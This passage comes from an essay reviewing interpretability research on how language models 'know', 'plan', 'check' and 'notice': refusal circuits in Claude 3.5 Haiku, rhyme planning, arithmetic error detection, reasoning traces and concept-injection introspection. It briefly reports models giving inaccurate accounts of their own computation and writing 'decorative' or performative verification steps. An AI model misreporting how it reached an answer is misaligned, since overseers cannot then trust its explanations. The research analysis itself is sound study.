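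The largest gap concerns attention. Because the copy borrows Haiku's attention weights, a graph can show that information passed from one token to another but, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "not why the model moved that information". A graph for GPT-2's name circuit would miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where other heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case in Haiku. When the model gives the opposite of "small", the antonym features seem to influence the "large" features by changing attention, and the graph can't show how.

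### Refusing by default

Michael Batkin is not a known sportsman. When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku writes that it is sorry but can't find a record of him.

In the graph for the start of this apology, features related to sport raise the scores of various sports, while a group labelled "can't answer" raises the score of the apology. The "can't answer" group is active in texts where an assistant corrects a question or says that it lacks information. It gets positive input from features that are active in nearly any chat, so it is on unless something else turns it off. It also gets positive input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default too when a name appears.

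Asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate groups labelled "known answer" and "known entity", and these inhibit the "can't answer" features. Roughly:

input to "can't answer" = input from chat features + input from "unknown name" − inhibition from "known answer"

Suppose the chat features contribute 3 to the group's input and the "unknown name" features contribute 2 (the numbers are invented). For Batkin, nothing inhibits the group, so the input is 5 and Haiku apologises. For Jordan, the "unknown name" features contribute nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 4, so the input is −1 and the group stays off. The sum determines whether the group turns on, so no part of the model has to consider whether to reply.

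Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. In some prompts, they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

| Question | Normal response | Change | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | apology | raise "known answer" | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
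| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | lower "known answer" | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | raise "unknown name" | no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | apology | raise "known answer" | an invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | a paper he didn't write | lower "known answer" | eventually a refusal |

Four of these results fit the account, and they show that the same group of features can produce a false answer or prevent one. The failure with "unknown name" doesn't fit. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activations, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The equation above is therefore better evidence for the direction of each feature's effect than for the size of that effect in an ordinary chat.

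### What makes a name count as known

The circuit explains how a "known answer" feature prevents an apology. It accounts for refusal fairly well without assuming an inner agent that decides to refuse, because the default refusal and its inhibition are both sums of contributions. But it doesn't explain what turns the "known answer" features on, which is the more interesting question.

For Jordan, the graph gives a partial answer. His name activates features specific to him, and these have positive weights to the "known answer" features. A general explanation might be that training produces features for names that come up often and connects them to the "known answer" group, while rare names never get such features. A name would then count as known because it has the right connections, and nothing in the model would need to inspect its own memory. Lindsey and colleagues don't test this for names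 in general, and their list of open questions includes "how does the model determine whether it knows the answer to a question?"

The Karpathy example suggests that the label "known answer" is too strong. Haiku credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write, and several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the familiar name activated them. If so, they respond at least partly to whether a person is familiar, rather than to whether the model has the requested fact. The paper also suggests that the "known answer" features are more general than a test for familiar names. Asking obscure questions about many famous people would help to separate the two possibilities.

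Haiku's inaccurate account of its own arithmetic is another reason not to read too much self-knowledge into the circuit that lets it decline a question about Batkin. The model adds 36 and 59 by two separate pathways, but when the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

Saying that Haiku can tell what it knows because it has a feature that knows this would be a homunculus error. Lindsey and colleagues mostly avoid it by leaving open how Haiku does this. They write that the model may just be making a "plausible guess" about what it is likely to know, based on who or what the question mentions. But "guess" needs an explanation as much as "knows" does.

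### Entity recognition in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already looked for features of this kind in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They first defined "known" by the model's behaviour. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as where a player was born. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the model could get some facts right by chance, or get the chosen facts about an entity wrong but others right.

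They then scored each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and kept the top ones, which rules out a feature that only separates famous players from obscure ones. The best features were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" feature in the smallest model is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

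The researchers asked the chat version of the small Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. They also altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the unaltered model uses that direction, because strengthening the features involved very large changes, about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself.

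Ferrando and colleagues also found some of what the Haiku graphs leave out. In Gemma, certain attention heads copy facts from the last token of a name to the position where the model answers, and they give that token more weight when the name is known. Strengthening the "unknown" feature at the name lowered this weight, even for known names. The feature apparently changes the name's key so that it matches the heads' queries less well, and the heads then copy less from it. So "the model knows too little to answer" can partly mean that later heads copy fewer facts.

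This explains what the feature does once it is active, but not how the model distinguishes LeBron James from an invented player called Wilson Brown. The researchers selected the features that best tracked correct recall. A feature that tracked how often a name appeared in the training data would probably pass the same test, because models tend to recall more about names they have seen often. Ferrando and colleagues say their results suggest models "might have self-knowledge", but that this may be specific to recalling facts. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed its answer only a little.

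Their definition of "known" is clearer than the label in the Haiku study because anyone can check it without looking inside the model. In both studies, though, "recognises" names a step for which researchers understand the effects much better than how it works.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

In the poetry case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a request for a rhyming couplet and the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These contributed to features at the end of the second line that raised the score of "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before finding a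 rhyme at the end.

These "planning features" are ordinary features for words. The one for "green", which the researchers took from another poem, is active on that word in many contexts, including misspellings. Such a feature is part of a plan because of where it is active and what it affects later.

The researchers tested this in several ways:

- **The last word.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green", at one token at a time. This changed the prediction of the last word only when they did it at the newline.
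- **The words before it.** In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" led to wording that suited "habit".
- **The whole line.** They activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the second line. It ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

For instance, after a first line that ended in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected word overrode the rhyme that the poem called for, but the line still makes sense. That is the more important result, because if the feature had only forced one word into the last position, the words before it often wouldn't have fit.

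The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Injecting a feature is also weaker evidence of how the model normally works than suppressing one that was already active, because injection shows only that the model can write towards the injected word.

We can describe most of this process without calling it a plan. A sound activates some rhyming words, one of those words makes a comparison more likely, and the same word later gets a high score. But because the attention weights are fixed, the analysis doesn't explain why the model uses information from the newline when it outputs "like", or why it outputs "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

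### Breadcrumbs and looking back

Information about a later word can be present early for reasons that have little to do with planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later. The experiments suggested that breadcrumbs explain the behavior of small models such as GPT-2, and that larger models do more pre-caching.

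*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs account for Gemma 2. Its experiments used a linear predictor to forecast tokens up to five positions ahead. The predictor relied less on features that looked pre-cached than on features directly useful for the next token. So being able to predict a future word from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model prepared for it.

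The breadcrumbs account could also explain the "rabbit" feature. A line about a rabbit may start differently from one about a habit. If so, the feature is already useful for choosing the first word. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions can't rule this out, because they show what the feature does, not why training produced it. But if the feature influences "like" and then "rabbit", it steers the line toward its ending, whatever its origin. The breadcrumbs account is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a model deliberately saves information for later than to the claim that an early feature controls later words.

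Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, build this distinction into a definition. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce that word at a later position, which they call forward planning.
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

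Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". Removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, since the model would write "is" with or without that representation.

They found a simple case that seems to meet both conditions. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They studied features in five Qwen-3 models, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually got this right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Smaller models often wrote "a", but multiplying the activation of their "accountant" features by five made "an" more likely in several of them. Much of the effect ran through separate features for choosing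 an article, so similar output directions for "accountant" and "an" don't fully explain it.

Couplets gave a different result. In the larger Qwen models, features active near the end of a line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound, so the model can find a rhyme without having prepared for it. When the researchers replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words it wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. This is forward planning without strong evidence of backward planning, and it resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected.

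### Testing the newline in other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors by averaging a model's activations on lines ending in one rhyme and subtracting the average for another. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

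To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. It chose one with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and roughly as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the models write towards a rhyme to some extent, but it is less clear that they settle on one at the line break. Steering worked in every model when applied to the last word of the first line, but this resembles changing "wing" to "night" in the prompt. A model that attends back to that word while writing would respond in the same way. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

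In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two positions more directly. They used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". In several of the larger models, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. They then replaced those activations with the ones from the other line. Only Gemma 3 27B regularly switched to the other rhyme. The other 13 models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, still depended on the last word of the first line and barely used the newline activations for the rhyme, even when the classifier could predict the rhyme from them.

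In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the newline's activations at the best single layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads account for most of this effect by copying information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied to the newline, the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two heads that carry rhyme information from the end of the first line to the words of the second. Patching these heads recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering in four examples. The analysis of Haiku holds attention weights fixed, which hides this kind of detail, and nobody has shown that Haiku uses similar heads.

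In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Haiku intervention on four small models, each with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline changed the text but not the rhyme. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and keeps the poem's own rhyme.

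These may have been the wrong features, because Jacopin had to choose them by the words they promote instead of tracing them back from a finished rhyme. A further test on Gemma 2 2B therefore used no features and replaced all activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

| Study | Model | Change at the newline | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | activate a word feature | 70%, in 25 poems |
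| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | replace activations at all layers | 67 of 100 |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other open models | replace activations at all layers | 0 to 7 of 100 for each model |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | replace activations at all layers | 11 of 1,260, against 4 without the change |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the Haiku test counted a particular word and the others counted any word with the right rhyme. Ma and Rui also used only five pairs of lines. Still, the newline result probably isn't peculiar to Haiku or to Anthropic's transcoder, and it's equally unlikely that language models in general plan rhymes there. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no sign of planning at the newline.

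Jacopin treats the negative result as a limit on where the original finding applies rather than a refutation. Larger models may plan where small ones don't, the plan may take a form that these tests miss, or the small models may improvise. The replacement test counts against the second possibility, at least for a plan stored at the newline in the one model tested. Jacopin also points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strongly they steered, which makes exact replication difficult. The most effective strength varied by a factor of 25 among the small models.

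Plans may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for similar features for code and cooking, and found none suitable for its test. It attributes the difference to poems and nursery rhymes being common enough online for models to develop features for particular sounds. The models could still plan in other areas in ways that such features don't reveal. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's computation reached only a few tokens ahead in strings generated by a grammar, but further when the model had to find a path. A circuit for couplets therefore doesn't show that Haiku has a general ability to plan.

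### From "outvoted" to "reasons backwards"

Lindsey and colleagues use agentive verbs that a reader could take as shorthand, as placeholders or as descriptions of a small agent. These verbs sometimes appear within a few sentences of each other.

| Phrase | What stands behind it | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| one pathway is "outvoted" | its contribution to the output is smaller than another's | shorthand |
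| "skeptical of user requests by default" | chat features activate the "can't answer" features | shorthand |
| "considering multiple alternatives" | features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together | shorthand |
| "reasons backwards" | "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, by a route that depends on unexplained attention | partly shorthand, partly placeholder |
| "know the extent of its own knowledge" | "known answer" features inhibit a refusal, but what activates them in general is unclear | placeholder |
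| "Knowing that it needs to produce a line" that rhymes | the account of the circuit starts from the sound of "it", after this supposed knowledge has done its work | small agent |

The last phrase credits the model with an understanding of its task that the circuit is never shown to produce. This isn't strictly a homunculus error, because the phrase's subject is the whole model. "Reasons backwards" is easier to defend, because the influence runs from the end of the line to an earlier word. But "like a rabbit" is a common phrase, so a learned association between "rabbit" and "like" could explain that influence, and many readers would expect "reasoning" to involve more than that.

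"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives some reasons for writing this way. It says that it simplifies heavily to communicate clearly, and that a faithful description of the mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large graph. It justifies "planning" on the grounds that the model represents more than one possible ending and that changing their relative strength changes the line. It also compares the work to biology. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, researchers from several laboratories explain that a model's mechanisms, like an organism's, "emerge without being intentionally programmed". Biologists often describe a part by what it does for the organism, and the comparison makes it natural to describe features in the same way.

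They also put some words, such as "metacognitive" and "thinking", in quotation marks, and call the feature labels "very rough interpretations". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method, similarly hedges by saying that the graphs "(partially) reveal" how a model came to "decide" on an output. "Decide" is harmless there if it means computing which token gets the highest score.

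The most useful caveat is in a passage headed "Meta-cognition, or Lack Thereof?", where Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, beyond telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Readers can see from this exactly which part of "know" remains unexplained. They have to work out what "reasons backwards" leaves unexplained from the general limits of the method.

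## Checking: how small models detect arithmetic errors

In the account of Haiku, the word "know" stands in for a step that nobody has explained. Bertolazzi and colleagues come much closer to explaining how models "check" arithmetic, and the mechanism they found isn't what the word suggests. They studied four small models from 2024: Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion).

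### Two places for a mistake

Each prompt contains a word problem and a worked solution, such as "Jane had 5 apples and got 8 more. 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples." The model should then judge the solution by answering "valid" or "invalid" (or a similar pair of words). A program filled in the solutions from eight templates, so the models were checking work they hadn't written.

The total appears twice, first as the *arithmetic result* after the equals sign and then as the *final numeric answer*. The researchers put a wrong number in one place or the other. Every total, right or wrong, lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong.

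To find the components behind the verdict, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. The method compares a flawed solution with the correct version and estimates, for each edge:

effect ≈ difference in activation × slope of the logit difference

The slope is the rate at which the logit difference between "valid" and "invalid" changes with the activation. If the activation differs by 0.5 and the slope is 2, the estimated effect is 1. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every edge, and Qwen2.5 has about 85,000 edges at each token position. The approximation needs only three passes through the network to cover them all, but it can be wrong if the slope changes between the two activation values. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting circuits may also be incomplete.

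For each template, they added edges, strongest first, until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the model's logit difference. They then kept the edges that recurred across templates. For Qwen2.5, this left 245 edges for mistakes in the result and 53 for mistakes in the final answer. The two circuits share 49 edges, which on their own preserve about 79% of the logit difference for the first kind of mistake and 83% for the second. The overlap makes sense if the circuit compares the two numbers, because a comparison gives the same result whichever number is wrong. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Math, where the 20 shared edges preserve only about 47%.

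The position of the edges also suggests a comparison. In all four models, most of the edges are in the middle layers at the final numeric answer, even when the mistake is in the equation. A model that computed 5 + 8 could have detected the mistake at "= 16", whereas a comparison requires the second number.

### Matching digits

The circuits contain consistency heads, such as head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5. On average over 5,000 prompts, this head links the second digit of the final answer to the second digit of the result with a high weight when the digits are the same and a low weight when they differ. Other heads do the reverse. Llama 3.2 doesn't split numbers into digits, so its heads presumably match whole numbers.

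Suppose a model relied on this comparison alone, and called a solution invalid whenever the second digits differed:

| Solution | Second digits | Verdict from matching | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples | 3 and 3 | valid | valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 6 and 3 | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 3 and 6 | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 6 and 6 | valid | invalid |

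The comparison doesn't use the 5 or the 8. It detects a wrong number only if the right number is also there to compare it with, so it misses the error when the solution repeats the wrong number.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the models on all of these cases. They counted a model as correct only if it gave the right verdict on both the flawed solution and its correct version, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 0%.

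| Model | Wrong result | Wrong final answer | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Perfect digit matching would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Qwen2.5-Math comes very close, but the other models don't. Qwen2.5 misclassifies many pairs that matching would get right, and Phi-3-Mini detects many repeated mistakes that matching would miss. Digit matching therefore can't be the whole explanation, especially for Phi-3-Mini.

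The researchers then tested whether the consistency heads control the verdict. They ran each model on solutions with a repeated mistake, but replaced the attention weights of a few consistency heads with those from a solution where only the result was wrong. They did this for two heads in Qwen2.5-Math, five in Phi-3-Mini and six in each of the other two models. Accuracy on repeated mistakes rose significantly in all four models.

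This shows that a few heads can change the verdict, but the intervention was strong. The researchers multiplied the copied weights by between 3.1 and 3.4, whereas a head's weights normally sum to one. The patch gave the models the attention pattern for two numbers that differ, and they responded as they usually do to such numbers, without getting any better at finding mistakes.

### A sum that comes too late

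All four models give the right total when they have to complete the equation themselves, but they apparently don't use this ability when they judge a solution. The order of the layers suggests that the sum becomes available too late. Using linear probes (simple classifiers), the researchers could reliably read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, and a head in layer 12 can't use a sum that first becomes available in layer 22.

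Higher layers could still use the sum, but the parts of the circuit found there are mostly MLPs, which can't move information between positions. The researchers use the term "validation gap" both for this separation and for the difference between how well the models add and how well they detect mistakes.

The researchers tried to bridge the gap by copying information from a high layer to a low one. At the "1" in "5 + 8 = 16", Qwen2.5 is predicting the next digit, so its activations there should contain information about the correct digit, 3. The researchers added the residual stream from this position in layer 22 to the residual stream at the "6" in layer 1. This made the correct digit available early enough for the consistency heads to use.

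| Model | Layers bridged | Accuracy on repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 22 to 1 | improved by around 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 22 to 1 | improved significantly |
| Llama 3.2 | 16 to 2 | improved modestly |
| Phi-3-Mini | 24 to 1 | improved significantly |

The 81% is presumably in percentage points, which would take Qwen2.5 from about 12% to about 93%. Its accuracy on solutions where only the result was wrong didn't fall much. This is better evidence about why the models fail than the head patching is, because the researchers supplied the sum instead of the signal for a mismatch.

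Phi-3-Mini is a partial exception to the gap. The probes found the sum more clearly in its middle layers than in those of the other models, and its circuit includes some attention heads in the higher layers. Either fact might help explain why it detected more repeated mistakes. But Qwen2.5-Math also had some information about the sum in its middle layers and detected the fewest, so having the sum there isn't enough to detect these mistakes reliably.

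A model can contain information about the right sum while it outputs a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on a set of three-digit additions, half of which it got wrong. In the last layers, probes could identify the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. The probes might have been doing the addition themselves, like the overly flexible maps that can make any algorithm fit a network. Sun and colleagues argue against this because the numbers being added were already easy to read in layer 5, but probes could predict the sum well only in much later layers. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

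Other probes predicted whether the model's answer was wrong, also with over 90% accuracy. As with the classifiers for true and false statements, this doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

### What the verb leads a reader to expect

Qwen2.5-Math, the model with extra mathematical training, was the best at catching a single wrong number and the worst at catching a repeated one. The the phrase "the model checks the answer" suggests that the model does the sum again and compares the totals. A reader who took it literally would expect a model that always gets 5 + 8 right to reject "5 + 8 = 16", however often the solution repeats the 16, and would probably expect the model with extra mathematical training to be the best checker.

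The digit-level account discharges "check" because a head that matches two digits can't determine whether a sum is right. Matching digits is much simpler than the ability it helps to explain, and we can describe it without an agentive verb, as an attention weight that depends on whether two digits are the same. This description also predicts that the models will fail on repeated mistakes. Saying only that certain heads "detect arithmetic errors" would have been a homunculus error, and it would not have predicted this failure.

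The study describes the heads' average attention patterns but doesn't derive them from the QK matrices, the way McDougall and colleagues did for the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2. It also doesn't trace how later MLPs turn the pattern into the word "invalid". It is easy to see how multiplying queries and keys could match digits, so these gaps matter less than they would if the study claimed that the heads do arithmetic.

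The finding comes from four small models adding single-digit numbers. Many other errors can't be found by matching digits. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had the larger Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its answers. It marked 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

A probe on the model's activations at the line break right after an answer predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject. The probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best prediction from the model's behaviour, including its stated confidence, scored 0.72. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, patching in the original activations at the line break restored the model's ability to detect errors.

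Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to an "evaluative process" that assesses how well the answer fits the question, and compare it to recognising a fact instead of recalling it. Their evidence shows where the outcome of this process is available and that the model's verdict can depend on it, but not how the model computes whether an answer fits. "Evaluate" is still a placeholder for that explanation.

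### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often with phrases like "wait, let me check". In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the components behind such checks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a number game called CountDown, using the training recipe of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, for example, the model tries one combination after another. It writes "not 28" after each failure and stops once it writes "this works".

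When the model had just reached the target, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call these "previous-token heads", but unlike GPT-2's heads of that name, they attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, disabled verification in nearly all of 300 test cases. The model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept trying. The three heads normally activate MLP neurons that promote words such as "success".

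These heads don't seem to recompute anything. The model does the arithmetic before giving its verdict, when it writes "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28" in its attempt. The heads then connect this 28 with the 28 in the prompt. If that is all the verification involves, an arithmetic error that happened to give 28 would pass, just as a repeated 16 passes in the smaller models.

Lee and colleagues chose this game because the prompt contains the number to compare with, which they note many other tasks don't provide. They also found other sets of heads that disable verification when switched off, so they don't claim to have the full circuit. In a general 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs, they had to switch off 351 heads, and even then the model usually rejected a correct solution at first and then reversed itself, writing the sum out again and noting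 that it worked.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model start a check. The researchers searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 for features that make the word "wait" more or less likely. Steering with some of these features made the model restart from an earlier step, double-check or express uncertainty. Steering strongly with others only made it repeat "wait". These features help explain when the model writes the words that introduce a check, but not how it finds a mistake.

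### Recovering from a planted mistake

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working of four reasoning models. On school maths problems, three models based on R1 rarely corrected the mistake in their working, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after their working had reached a wrong one. The researchers infer that the models silently detect the mistake, and call this a "hidden critique ability".

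A simpler possibility is that the models solve the problem again while writing the final answer, without detecting any error, which is the opposite of what Bertolazzi and colleagues found. To test whether the models were ignoring their working, the researchers hid the original question in one experiment and made the answer start with a reference to the working in another. The models still sometimes recovered. But the working may contain the numbers needed to redo the sum, so these tests don't seem to rule out recomputation.

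The researchers also built a "critique vector" from the average difference between activations after flawed working and after correct working. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector clearly affects recovery, and it promotes words such as "wait" and "actually", but we can't learn how the model finds the mistake by calling it a critique vector. Recovery was also much rarer without planted mistakes, when a right final answer followed a wrong conclusion in the working in at most 1.9% of cases.

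In some models, finding a mistake seems to be harder than fixing it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four open models state their confidence at each step of a maths problem. At their first mistake, they still reported an average confidence of between 95.1% and 99.9%. When Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at that step, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the inserted figure was 95%.

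### Checks that the model writes out

None of these studies identifies a component that recomputes a result inside the network to check it. A reasoning model can recompute a result by writing the calculation out again, which uses the same components as any other addition. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists this as one kind of check, along with testing a result against the problem's conditions, looking for counterexamples, and confirming that a value is the smallest or largest possible.

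A written check may have no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that models wrote after they had settled on an answer, and the answer never changed. The paper presents this as evidence that the models weren't actively checking. A real check that confirms an answer would also leave it unchanged, but one would expect at least a few revisions in 1,704 steps.

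Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this more directly by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

score = ½ × (size of effect with earlier steps intact + size of effect with earlier steps changed)

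If the two effects are 0.002 and 0.006, the score is 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On a set of competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, were decorative. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

Sometimes a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on earlier steps that the researchers had altered. Adding a steering vector at the check made the model use the check and answer correctly in at best about 51% of these cases. The vector also tended to increase the model's attention to the steered step. A correct written recalculation therefore isn't enough to show that the model has checked its answer, because later tokens may depend little on it.

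## Noticing: how models report a concept injected into their activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released in 2025), Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on something that appears only in their activations. The study used a form of steering called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. Adding this vector to the residual stream pushes the model towards bread, even though the word isn't in the prompt.

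Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. When Lindsey injected the vector for "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did detect a thought, and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. In many failures, the model simply denied detecting anything. In one such denial, after an injection of "ocean", it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".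 Very strong injections made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

### Why naming the concept is the easy part

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The report describes the internal state correctly.
2. **Grounding.** If the state had been different, the report would have been different too.
3. **Internality.** The state affects the report directly, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
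4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents a fact about its state, such as "there is a thought about bread", before it reports it. It doesn't just turn the state into words.

Injection tests the first three well, because the experimenter chooses the state and the model reports a detection before it has written anything about the concept. Lindsey says the evidence for the fourth is only indirect.

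The fourth criterion matters because a model can name the concept through ordinary steering. A "bread" vector raises the score of the word "bread", so a model that has already written "the thought is about" will tend to continue with "bread". Steering doesn't explain why the model would write "Yes, I detect an injected thought", because those words have nothing to do with bread. Lindsey therefore singles out noticing as the step to explain, and suggests that the model must compute whether its representations fit the rest of the context.

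The vector may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming a detection may just be a way to do so. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, so the chance to mention the concept apparently doesn't explain these detections.

Lindsey also speculates that models contain an "anomaly detection mechanism". This phrase explains little by itself, since it replaces "notices" with "detects". But Lindsey presents it as a guess about what to look for, so it is an open placeholder for an explanation.

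### Features that switch off a "No"

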